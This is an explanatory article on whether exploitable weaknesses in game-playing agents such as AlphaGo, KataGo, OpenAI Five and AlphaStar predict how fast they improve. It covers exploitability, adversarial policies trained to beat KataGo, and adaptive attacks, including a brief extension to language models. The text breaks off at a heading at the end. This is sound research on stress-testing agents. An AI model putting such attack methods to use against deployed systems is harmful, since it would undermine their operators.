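# Whether exploitable weaknesses in learned agents predict how fast they improve

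## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A learned agent is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Game-playing programs are the best-studied examples. Several play far better than any human, yet some have a weakness that lets a much poorer player beat them repeatedly. In Go, a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones, KataGo beats professionals but misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. The earlier program AlphaGo misread a position in the one game it lost to the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

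People who watch such a failure tend to infer either that the agent is close to the limit of what its kind of training can do or that more training will soon remove the fault. Gary Marcus leaned toward the first view in *David beats Go-liath*, where he took the attack on KataGo as one more demonstration that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, does not do what people do. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* included support for both views. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell saw a general flaw in systems that learn only what their training covers, while KataGo's developer was already working on a fix. Scientific American later asked whether the attack was a one-off or pointed to a fundamental weakness.

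Both conclusions conflate three speeds that can differ a great deal. The speed of repair is how soon a particular trick stops working. The speed at which exploitability falls is how soon it becomes hard for any opponent, with any trick, to beat the agent reliably. The growth of average strength is how fast the agent's results improve against ordinary opponents or on ordinary test items. A programmer can block one trick in an afternoon with a rule that forbids the losing move, and leave the agent just as easy to beat by other means. An agent can also gain strength for years while keeping the same weakness, if ordinary opponents never exploit it. When many different failures have one underlying cause (a family of weaknesses), a repair may remove one member and leave the rest.

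### Average strength and exploitability

Most of the agents in question learned by self-play, which *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) describes as training an agent against itself or previous versions of itself. This requires no human teacher, and the opponent improves as the agent does, so the games stay close enough to learn from.

Researchers usually report the result as an Elo rating. The Elo model gives each agent $v$ a single number $f(v)$ and predicts that $v$ beats $w$ with probability

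$$P(v \text{ beats } w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,(f(v)-f(w))}},$$

where $\alpha$ only sets the scale. On the scale customary in chess, a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%. The rating depends on who else is in the pool. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the ratings of fixed agents moved considerably when the set of opponents changed, and for that reason offers its Elo figures only as supplementary information.

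An average over a pool also leaves open how the agent would do against an opponent outside it. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this as the reason for looking at the worst case: during self-play nobody knows which adversary the agent will eventually meet. The worst case has an exact definition in a two-player zero-sum game, a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $v(\pi,\sigma)$ be the average payoff to an agent that plays strategy $\pi$ against an opponent that plays $\sigma$. The opponent's best response to $\pi$ is whichever $\sigma$ makes that payoff lowest. Let $v^{*}$ be the value of the game, the average payoff that a perfect player can guarantee against anybody. The agent's exploitability is then its shortfall from perfect play when it meets a best response:

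$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=v^{*}-\min_{\sigma}v(\pi,\sigma).$$

No opponent can do better against an agent with zero exploitability than against perfect play, though the agent may not take full advantage of a weak opponent's mistakes. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines exploitability from the opponent's side, as the opponent's payoff from a best response minus its payoff in a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone). The two definitions agree because the game is zero-sum.

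When both players' strategies are tested, papers combine the two shortfalls differently. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) average them, while *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) adds them. The figure reported for the same pair of strategies can therefore be twice as large in one paper as in another.

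### Rock, paper, scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to do all of this by hand. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Perfect play means choosing each move a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0.

A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, breaks even against an opponent who picks at random. Against an opponent who always plays paper, rock loses half the games, scissors wins a quarter and paper ties the rest, so the player's average is −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. No other strategy lowers that average further, so the player's exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25.

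| Strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Against a random player | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock 50%, paper 25%, scissors 25% | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every strategy in the table looks the same to a random opponent, from perfect play to the most exploitable play the game allows.

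Suppose a learner plays against a copy of itself and always adopts the best response to its opponent's last strategy. *InnateCoder* (2025) calls this iterated best response and describes it as perhaps the simplest form of self-play. If the learner starts with rock, it switches to paper, which beats rock. An opponent who plays paper can now only tie, but one who plays scissors wins. The learner then switches to rock, which beats scissors, and the cycle repeats. It fixes each weakness in one step, but its exploitability stays at 1 and its average strength against a random player stays at 0. Each version also beats the previous one in every game, so a developer who tested only against the previous version would see what looked like steady progress.

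Fictitious play, an old method from game theory, fixes this by computing each new response against a mixture of all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, that mixture approaches one third each, although any single response may still be pure rock, paper or scissors. Practical self-play lies between these two procedures because it changes the agent in small steps and often keeps some older versions among the opponents. The bare cycle is a limiting case that doesn't describe how Go programs train.

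The answer therefore depends largely on how closely a real game resembles rock-paper-scissors. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that any game in a broad class splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, the result between agents $v$ and $w$ is the difference of their ratings, $f(v)-f(w)$. The best response to any agent is then the highest-rated agent, so exploitability equals $f_{\max}-f(v)$. Each point of rating gained lowers exploitability by one point, which makes two of the three speeds the same. In a purely cyclic game, every agent's results average to zero over the whole population of possible opponents, so average strength cannot grow, although exploitability can still rise or fall.

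Balduzzi and colleagues say that self-play assumes transitivity, meaning that an agent that beats the latest version will also beat all the earlier ones. Most games have both transitive and cyclic parts, and a handful of agents isn't enough to show how much of each a game has. For example, someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better.

### Attacks, defences and what they cost

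The minimum in the formula can't be computed exactly for chess or Go, because there are far too many positions to search for a true best response. Timbers and colleagues instead approximate the best response by training an agent against a victim (the agent under attack) that has stopped learning. Because the victim is then a fixed part of the environment, this is an ordinary learning problem with one learner.

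An adversarial policy is a way of playing trained solely to beat one victim. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) let their adversary place stones or pass like any other player. During training, it could also run the victim's network on any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. They wanted to exclude the uninteresting case in which the adversary is just a stronger player, so they looked for a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some baseline player, and the baseline player beats the adversary.

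A successful attack gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, since a true best response would do at least as well. A failed search is much weaker evidence, because the agent may be robust or the search may have been poor.

In games that end in a plain win or loss, exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong players from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, though the first is plainly the better player. They suggest measuring how hard it is to learn to exploit each program, for instance by how much training it takes. This is the attack cost, meaning the computing power, time or skilled labour that a working attack requires. Wang and colleagues track it too, because anyone could "attack" a Go program by training a better one for longer. But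 attack cost depends on the methods attackers have at the time, so a better search method can lower it even when the victim hasn't changed.

The usual defence is adversarial training, further training on the attacks or positions that made the agent fail. Replaying the old attack afterwards shows whether the agent has learned to meet that attack. Testing whether it has become harder to beat requires an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or retrains after the defence is in place. At every step, the learner in rock-paper-scissors would pass a replay test but fail an adaptive one.

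The same terms apply to systems that don't play games. For an image classifier or a language model, the adversary is whoever chooses the input, average strength is the score on ordinary test items, and worst-case performance is the score on inputs selected to cause failure. The exception is $v^{*}$, because there is often no agreed figure for perfect play. Researchers instead report error rates or attack success rates under stated limits on the attacker.

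### What would count as evidence

The existence of a weakness predicts very little about how fast an agent will improve. Wang and colleagues observe that any Go program must have weak spots because the game is too complex for optimal play to be tractable, and a property that every agent has cannot distinguish fast improvers from slow ones. It is more informative to know how easily the attacker found the weakness, how much training had already failed to remove it, and whether agents of different designs share it.

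The evidence for repair is a dated record of the same attack against later versions of the same agent. If the attack stops working while ordinary self-play continues unchanged, ordinary training was enough to fix the weakness. If it stops working only after someone trains the agent on the losing positions, the delay depends on the developers' attention at least as much as on the agent's capacity to learn.

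Measuring exploitability requires a new attack on each version of an agent, with roughly the same method and budget each time. Head-to-head results are not a substitute. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), which studies a digital card game, warns that success against other agents does not translate into robustness against a best response.

Average strength is the hardest of the three. An agent still in training normally gets stronger, with or without a known flaw, so a rising rating after a weakness is discovered is not by itself evidence that the weakness predicted the improvement. A better test would take agents of similar strength and training budget, some easy to exploit and some hard, and compare how fast each group improved from that point on. If both groups improved equally fast, exploitability did not predict gains in strength.

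### Two expectations

One might expect an agent with an exploitable weakness to improve quickly, because the weakness is an easy source of training signal. An agent that wins nearly every game learns little from winning another; Balduzzi and colleagues show that under the Elo model the signal from a much weaker opponent almost vanishes. The agent can learn more from a game it reliably loses, provided it sometimes happens to find a move that avoids the loss. Ding uses this idea in training. A second network, the exploiter, keeps learning a best response to the main agent's current play, which forces the main agent to practise the parts of the game it is still bad at. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, showed similar confidence when Communications of the ACM asked him about that program's "delusions", persistent holes in its evaluation of a position. He answered that the solution was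 to be more principled and to trust trial-and-error learning more.

This argument is strongest for repair. Extending it to exploitability also requires assuming that fixing one fault does not create another, while extending it to average strength requires assuming that the fix teaches the agent something it can use in ordinary games. Learning to handle a position well may not raise the agent's Elo rating if ordinary opponents never bring that position about.

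The rival expectation is that the weakness will last because training does not reach it. This expectation rests on a selection effect. Self-play searches for ways to beat the current agent, and Wang and colleagues note that it tends to have already found the easy exploits and trained the agent to resist them. Faults that remain after millions of games are therefore likely to be harder than average for self-play to find or fix.

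A fault can escape correction in training in two ways. The agent may never reach the relevant positions when it plays itself, in which case a developer can supply them. Or the network's design may make the right judgement hard to learn even from plenty of examples, in which case more games of any kind will help slowly. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, writing as lightvector, called that program's weakness fundamental to the training method of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor, when used with standard convolutional networks, which combine information from small local patches of the board. The same developer was working on a fix. This is consistent with the claim because the claim is about what the training method can achieve unaided, and a fix made by hand doesn't test that.

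## AlphaGo's lost game in 2016 and the versions that followed

AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. Lee, who had won 18 international titles, lost the first three. He played white in the fourth, on 13 March, and Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. At move 78 Lee wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. AlphaGo made a mistake in reply at move 79 and resigned after 180 moves.

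Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter the same day that AlphaGo had estimated its chance of winning at around 70% at move 79 (us-patent.info's *human outsmarts ai alphago program loses a game to go champion lee* reproduces his messages). The estimate fell sharply only at move 87. Engadget's *Google AI finally loses to Go world champion* adds that AlphaGo did not adapt its style of play until move 87, so for eight moves it played as if it were still comfortably ahead.

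Lee's move 78 was strong but probably not decisive in itself. Solomon, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a discussion among Go players, argued that a different reply at move 79 would have left Lee worse off. That reply was hard to find, and another contributor noted that the professional An Younggil had not seen it while watching. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a page from the Go analysis company AI Sensei, supports Solomon's view, since its KataGo engine keeps a comfortable lead in the continuation. If they are right, AlphaGo was still winning after move 78 and lost through its own misjudgement.

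### Why the search missed the reply

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a tree search. The policy network, first trained on the games of strong human players, gave each legal move a probability. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. The search used both networks to simulate possible continuations.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule by which a later version chooses what to explore, and they describe it as almost identical to the rule in the first AlphaGo. In a position $s$, each simulation follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

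$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through the move, $P$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. If all the moves have looked equally good so far, the search spreads its simulations roughly in proportion to $P$.

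A contributor to the same discussion as Solomon recalled an interview in which Hassabis said AlphaGo gave Lee's wedge a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. If that figure came from the policy network, as the contributor guessed, the search would first try the wedge only after about 10,000 simulations of other moves. AlphaGo had therefore probably analyzed the wedge very little before Lee played it.

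This doesn't fully explain the bad reply, because AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on move 79 with the wedge already on the board. Aja Huang of DeepMind offered two possible causes in a talk at Leiden University on 29 June 2016, according to wineandgolover (2016), in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, and other forum members. The right answer may have depended on events too deep in the tree for the search to reach, or the value network may have been weak in this kind of position because its training set had too few similar ones.

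Both causes could have contributed. Since $Q$ is an average of evaluations, extra simulations do not help if the network makes the same error in every position they reach. The search has to get past the point where the damage becomes obvious, which was several moves away in game 4. For this reason, another participant in the discussion doubted that a longer search at move 79 would have saved the game.

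The exploration rule may also explain how such a gap can survive self-play. The program's own search generates the training games, so a move to which the policy network gives a very low probability rarely appears in them, and the value network is rarely trained on the positions that follow. Silver and colleagues used 1,600 simulations per move in the training games of AlphaGo Zero, a later version. On the assumption above, a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would not be tried even once in that many simulations. They also mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search. With about 280 legal moves, their settings raise the average probability of such a move to roughly 1 in 1,000, although in any single search the noise falls mostly on a few moves.

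### Two readings of the loss

After the first games, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016) that people could no longer spot AlphaGo's mistakes. If a professional thought one move best and AlphaGo played another, people should infer that the professional was wrong. After AlphaGo lost game 4, he added a note conceding that the loss had at least partly invalidated this argument. He now thought that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that machines might remain partly superhuman but exploitable by people for longer than he had expected. He left open whether the fault was fundamental or superficial.

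A blog commenter replied that the result meant only that AlphaGo was somewhat better than Lee. In the commenter's view, Lee had outplayed AlphaGo in one game, and there was no bug because the algorithm had done what its designers intended.

The readings lead to different forecasts. If AlphaGo was superhuman with bugs, its losses should come from a few identifiable misjudgements, and fixing those should make it nearly unbeatable for people even if the rest of its play stayed the same. If it was only somewhat better than Lee, it had no particular fault to fix, so its losses would become rarer only as its play improved overall. Lee could expect to win a few more games in the meantime.

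Game 5, two days later, was a small test of whether Lee had found a weakness he could exploit again. DW's *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* reports that after winning game 4, Lee said AlphaGo had more difficulty playing black and responded badly to unexpected moves. He nevertheless asked to play black himself. Fan, Gu and Zhou (2016), in *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's own commentary, explain that he had already won with white and wanted to prove he could also win with black. Playing black meant he could not try the simplest attack, which was to repeat his moves from game 4 and see whether AlphaGo repeated its own.

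Garlock, managing editor of the American Go E-Journal, reported a commentator's view that Lee had been trying one strategy since game 2 and that it had worked in game 4. The commentator expected Lee to take territory in game 5, let AlphaGo build a large framework, and then invade it. Lee lost game 5 after 280 moves.

AlphaGo let a group of its stones die during that game, which looked to humans like another blunder. Fan and colleagues found in the program's data that its estimated winning chances had barely changed, and that they were above 70% within ten moves. Lee had evidently not found a reliable way to beat AlphaGo, though a single game, played with the other colour, could not show that none existed.

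### Silver's account of the delusions

David Silver later said that the team had known about AlphaGo's delusions before the match. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver*, recorded before the 2020 pandemic, he said that a delusion arose in around one game in five and distorted AlphaGo's judgement for tens of moves. AlphaGo's level seemed far beyond any human's except during a delusion, when the opposite was true. Silver had therefore predicted a score of 4–1.

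This supports Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo in March 2016. Hassabis's figures do too. The estimate stayed near 70% for eight moves after the decisive mistake and then collapsed, which looks more like one large misjudgement than a gradual decline. The commenter was right that the code had not malfunctioned, but a gap in what a program has learned can make it lose games just as a programming error can. Silver did not say how many games his figure was based on, and he was describing his own team's work some years later.

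He also described how people who know of one failure can easily see others that aren't there. During game 5, the DeepMind team was convinced that AlphaGo's evaluation was another delusion. They realised only in the last few moves that it had been right all along.

Silver also said he trusted reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to fix the delusions because, when a program rates a position as winning and then loses, the loss is evidence that the rating was wrong, and the program can correct it. He traced the delusions to several sources, including the human games AlphaGo had started from, the search and the learning algorithm. He extended the same principle to a program that starts from random play and learns entirely by itself. AlphaGo Zero did this for Go, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a related Japanese game.

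Silver told the podcast that he had the idea for AlphaZero on his honeymoon, before the match with Lee, and that he wanted a method that used no human knowledge and could be applied to other domains. He described the correction of errors, including delusions, as the reason it worked rather than his motive for inventing it. He had put the odds of matching the earlier program at about even.

Silver's interviewer asked whether correcting one error might open up others, and Silver agreed that it does. But he cited a theoretical guarantee that if a program could store every position of a two-player game in a table, repeated self-improvement would lead it to perfect play, despite any new errors along the way. Go has about $10^{170}$ positions, as Silver pointed out, and no computer could hold such a table. A neural network has to generalise from the positions it has seen, and the guarantee doesn't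 establish how long any particular weakness in such a network will last.

### How fast DeepMind repaired the fault

Huang announced at Leiden, 108 days after the game, that the problem was gone. Given the position after Lee's move 78, the latest version of AlphaGo found the correct reply. A forum member who watched the recording had the impression that DeepMind had mostly just trained the program longer. If so, the fix required no special treatment of the losing position, as one would expect from Silver's account.

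An audience member asked how many more holes like this one AlphaGo's network contained. The forum's notes on the session give no answer, but Silver later offered some relevant evidence. He told Communications of the ACM that the team had started with 100 positions that produced delusions, and that AlphaZero evaluated all of them correctly by the end of its training. When the team restarted the algorithm from new random weights, it fixed the same delusions in roughly the same order.

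This is stronger evidence than the single position from game 4, because it covers a hundred cases. The regular order also suggests that some types of weakness consistently take self-play longer to fix than others. For example, Silver and colleagues report that ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things a human beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero came to understand them only much later in its training.

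The team had already caught a program making a mistake in each of the hundred positions. The result shows that ordinary self-play can remove known faults of this type within one training run, but it doesn't show how many unknown ones remain.

### What the later wins measure

In January 2017, a later version called AlphaGo Master beat the strongest human professionals 60–0 in online games. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the same version that had played Lee. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11.

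At the old rate of one game in five, Master would have had delusions in about twelve of its 60 games, but it won all 60. Against professionals playing ordinary games, delusions had become much rarer or much less damaging. Sixty straight wins are still compatible with a game-losing delusion in up to one game in twenty, and an opponent who had searched for one could trigger it more often.

The matches between programs are weaker evidence about exploitability. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and Master 4,858, and for that gap the Elo formula predicts that AlphaGo Zero would win 87 games in 100. It won 89, almost exactly what average strength predicted. The version that played Lee had not trained to find AlphaGo Zero's weak points either, and its hundred losses to AlphaGo Zero mostly confirm that it was the weaker player.

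AlphaGo Zero's training had a similar limitation. Silver and colleagues had each new network play 400 games against the best one so far, and adopted it if it won more than 55% of them. A fault that both networks share gives neither an advantage unless one of them exploits it. Learning progressed smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier work had led the researchers to expect. This suggests that strategies in ordinary Go play do not beat one another in a cycle, as they do in rock-paper-scissors, but the progress was measured by ratings, which could miss a rare line of play that loses.

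On the day of the loss, Silver said that it is hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone, and that this was why the team had come to Korea, according to beSUCCESS. Apart from Master's games, the evidence for the later versions comes almost entirely from internal evaluations. Nobody has published an adaptive attack on Master or AlphaGo Zero, so it is unknown whether exploitability fell or how quickly.

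The versions of AlphaGo that followed may still have had exploitable weaknesses, even if they could handle the position after Lee Sedol's move 78. KataGo, another Go program, handles that position without trouble but still loses to opponents who exploit its misjudgement of circular groups.

### Strength before and after the loss

Average strength certainly grew, but several things changed along with the repair. Silver and colleagues rated the versions in one tournament, with five seconds of thinking time per move:

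| Version | Best-known result against people | Learned from | Network design | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | Human games, then self-play | Original | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | Human games, then self-play | Original, larger | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Won 60–0 online, January 2017 | Human games, then self-play | New | 4,858 |
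| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | None | Self-play only | New | 5,185 |

The new network design alone made the program much stronger. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of games and found that switching to a more modern type, the residual network, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. All four were trained on games by AlphaGo Zero, so these gains don't correspond exactly to the program's actual history, but together they are nearly as large as the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero played using four of Google's specialised chips, compared with AlphaGo Lee's 48, so the improvement did not come from more computing power during play. Training did take a lot of computation, with 29 million games of self-play in the 40-day run.

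Master began its training with human games and used AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted inputs, yet it won all 60 of its online games, so that record did not require discarding human knowledge. The new network, the new learning algorithm and additional training are all possible causes, and the published results do not separate their effects.

The ratings also suggest that AlphaGo improved quickly, and at about the same rate, both before and after game 4, which first showed its weakness to people outside DeepMind. It gained 595 points in the five months between the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, or about 120 a month, and 1,119 in the ten months from then until Master's online games, or about 110 a month. A forecaster who had ignored the lost game in March 2016 and assumed the earlier rate would continue would have come close to Master's rating. However, the dates are those of public matches,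 not training runs, and two intervals are too few to establish a trend.

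## Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents that humans learned to beat

OpenAI twice invited the public to beat its agents for Dota 2, whereas few people outside DeepMind ever played AlphaGo's successors. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and buys items with gold earned during the game. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march toward each base. OpenAI began in 2017 with a smaller contest between two heroes.

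### A purchase missing from the training

The timeline in OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) shows how quickly the one-against-one bot improved. On 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional tester. On 7 August it beat a professional and a former professional, both 3–0. A third opponent, the professional Pajkatt, lost 2–1 but won a game by buying a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight and then healed himself. The bot was generally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent with an early wand because OpenAI had restricted its training to a few dozen sets of purchases that did not include this one.

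The developers added the purchase to the list and kept training. Three days later the bot beat Sumail, a leading one-against-one player, 6–0. Sumail noticed that the bot had learned to cast an attack from out of his sight. A magic wand gains charges when an enemy uses abilities in view, so this keeps the wand weak. The developers hadn't known this rule. The habit suggests that the bot had learned something general about wands, although OpenAI reports no rematch with Pajkatt to confirm that the fix worked.

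Further self-play alone fixed another fault that appeared that week. A new version of the bot kept losing health at the start of each game because it was baiting its opponents, other copies of the bot, into attacking too eagerly. With more self-play, the copies learned to counter the bait. In the meantime, the developers combined the two versions, using Monday's bot for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game, and finished twenty minutes before the next professional arrived.

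On 11 August, OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced that the bot had been undefeated against many top professionals that week. At The International, the game's main annual tournament, visitors then played over 1,000 games against it and could try anything they liked. They found three kinds of exploit:

- A player could lure the bot's creeps away each time they appeared, until dozens were chasing him around the map and the bot's undefended tower fell.
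- Two particular items, bought at the start, made a player fast enough to get an early kill. He then needed only one more.
- A very skilled player could kill the bot at once by landing three to five attacks in quick succession.

Several players who managed the last of these had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, lower than most of the professionals the bot had beaten. OpenAI expected that it could fix all three in the same way as the wand problem, but this was only a forecast, because its developers had already turned to the full game. They wrote that the full game would require a system that could handle strange situations it had never seen.

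### The team version's losses and wins

OpenAI trained the team version, OpenAI Five, as a new agent instead of repairing the earlier bot. It started from random parameters and used no human games or search. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reported that OpenAI Five discovered creep blocking, a way of slowing one's own creeps, by itself. The developers had to train the earlier bot separately to do this.

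Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list its main matches:

| Date | Opponents | Won–lost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI staff and an audience team | 4–0 | Same heroes on both sides, several couriers, no invisibility |
| 5 August 2018 | Match commentators | 2–1 | Several couriers; audience chose heroes in the lost game |
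| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Several couriers |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming; a team of Chinese veterans | 0–2 | Heroes fixed in advance |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Fixed heroes, then a draft |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | Mixed |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Drafts |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 | Drafts |

OpenAI Five's loss on 5 August revealed little about its weaknesses, because the audience had picked its heroes. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's bot handily beat a team of professional Dota players* reports that the agent estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% from the start. That estimate was accurate, unlike AlphaGo's assessment of its position in the game it lost to Lee Sedol.

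The four losses that followed look more like a real weakness. Berner and colleagues report that early in training, OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to gathering resources. It often won within 20 minutes if the fights went well, but if its opponents avoided them it fell behind and lost, often after more than 45 minutes. The four losses lasted between 39 and 52 minutes. In October, two of its wins over Team Lithium took more than 48 minutes, so within six weeks of The International it could win a long game against professionals. But Lithium was a different team and may not have tried to avoid fights.

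### What changed after the losses

OpenAI (2019) credited the agent's improvement since The International to eight times as much computing power for training. The version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the version that had lost at The International. OpenAI acknowledged that this figure was biased toward the newer version, because the games used rules that only that version had trained on.

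The record of changes kept by Berner and colleagues complicates this explanation. A new version of the game arrived on 17 August 2018. The next day, four days before the first match at The International, the developers cut each team's couriers, the units that carry items from the shop, from several to one. They also removed some inputs that they called "cheating" observations. The agent that lost therefore had only days to adjust, and some of its later improvement may have been recovery from these changes. On 26 August the developers enlarged the network from about 44 million parameters to 157 million.

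OpenAI also lengthened the period over which its Dota 2 agent weighed future rewards, from one minute to fourteen over the training run. In a separate experiment, agents that continued training with a longer period won more often than the agent they had started from. The longer period may have helped especially in long games, but the experiment measured only the overall win rate.

Randomised training games are more likely to protect against surprises such as Pajkatt's wand. OpenAI varied the heroes and the order in which they gained abilities. It also deleted items at random from each hero's shopping list and added others that people often buy. These item changes covered many missing purchases, where the wand repair had covered only one. Berner and colleagues thought the agent needed such variety to be robust against people, but the match results don't show how much it helped, because other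 things changed too.

Loosening the rules made the game harder to learn, so it can't explain the wins. The remaining restrictions did protect the agent, however. OpenAI Five played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which left about 4.9 million possible pairings of teams. OpenAI could estimate the chance of winning for each pairing in advance and choose heroes accordingly. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, pointed out that this exhaustive calculation would be infeasible with the full set of heroes. When OpenAI tried training with up to 25 heroes, the agent reached about the 95th percentile of human players with the new ones, and OpenAI judged that its play with them was improving too slowly to be ready for the match with OG.

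The best evidence on how much each change contributed comes from Rerun, an agent OpenAI trained from scratch after the match with OG, the world champions, using the final rules, network and inputs. OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation by the time it beat OG. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second, kept up for a day.) Rerun used 150 and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. If OpenAI's factor of eight is right, the version that lost in August 2018 had already used about 100, so Rerun used perhaps 50% more computation than that version.

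More training therefore can't explain the whole gain, and much of it must come from the design choices people made over those ten months. The original run also levelled off at a lower standard than Rerun reached, which suggests that repeatedly modifying the agent during training had limited how good it became. However, Rerun achieved its 98% win rate against a single opponent that wasn't trained to exploit its weaknesses.

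### Four days against the public

OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five from 18 to 21 April 2019, partly to find out how exploitable it was. Irpan expected some teams to win because so many would be trying. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and that OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of these wins, the human team left before the end. Excluding those games, OpenAI Five won 99.0%.

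The public played 459 games before anyone won, according to GamesBeat. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won first. In all, 29 teams won 42 games, and ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that one of them won ten in a row. That team relied on split-pushing, in which players attack buildings in separate parts of the map and avoid fighting as a group.

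Ten straight wins are very unlikely to be luck, because a method that worked half the time would win all ten games only about once in a thousand tries. The other 28 winning teams had only 32 wins between them. Either split-pushing took a lot of skill or the streak came too late for other teams to copy it.

Split-pushing also resembles the way OpenAI Five had lost in its early months. By April the agent could gather resources when it was behind, but Berner and colleagues say that it still relied heavily on large group battles. A team that avoids these battles removes much of the agent's advantage. If the resemblance is real, ten months of training had made one weakness much harder to exploit but had not eliminated it. OpenAI shut the agent down on 22 April, the day after the public games ended, so nobody could try split-pushing against a later version.

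### AlphaStar's loss and its Grandmaster rating

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player gathers resources, constructs buildings and commands an army in real time. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with different units. In December 2018, a preliminary version of DeepMind's AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, although TLO wasn't playing his usual race. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that this version did not have to move a camera around the map, as human players must. DeepMind then built a prototype that had to move the camera, and MaNa beat it in a live game in January 2019.

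MaNa may have learned something from his five earlier games against AlphaStar. But he beat a different agent from the one he had practised against, and having to control the camera was itself a handicap. In a later test with agents that had only imitated human players, the camera cut the win rate against the game's built-in Elite opponent from 96% to 87%. One game isn't enough to tell whether MaNa won because he had found a weakness or because the agent was weaker overall.

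Google DeepMind (2019) started the next training run from agents that had learned only by imitating people, instead of repairing the January agent. It carried nothing over from earlier experiments. After 44 days of further training, the final agents played 30 games with each race on the game's official server. They won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg, which ranked them above 99.8% of active players and in the top league, Grandmaster. The imitation-trained agents had ranked above 84%.

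These games measured AlphaStar's average strength, and DeepMind's setup made the agent hard to exploit. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and DeepMind halted an earlier round of testing because the agent's anonymity broke down after 50 games. Vinyals and colleagues say that the results do not directly measure how it would do against people who could play it repeatedly. Most of its 29 losses were to opponents the server had matched to its rating, so they can't be compared with OpenAI Five's 42 losses to teams of all skill levels.

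### One round of the league

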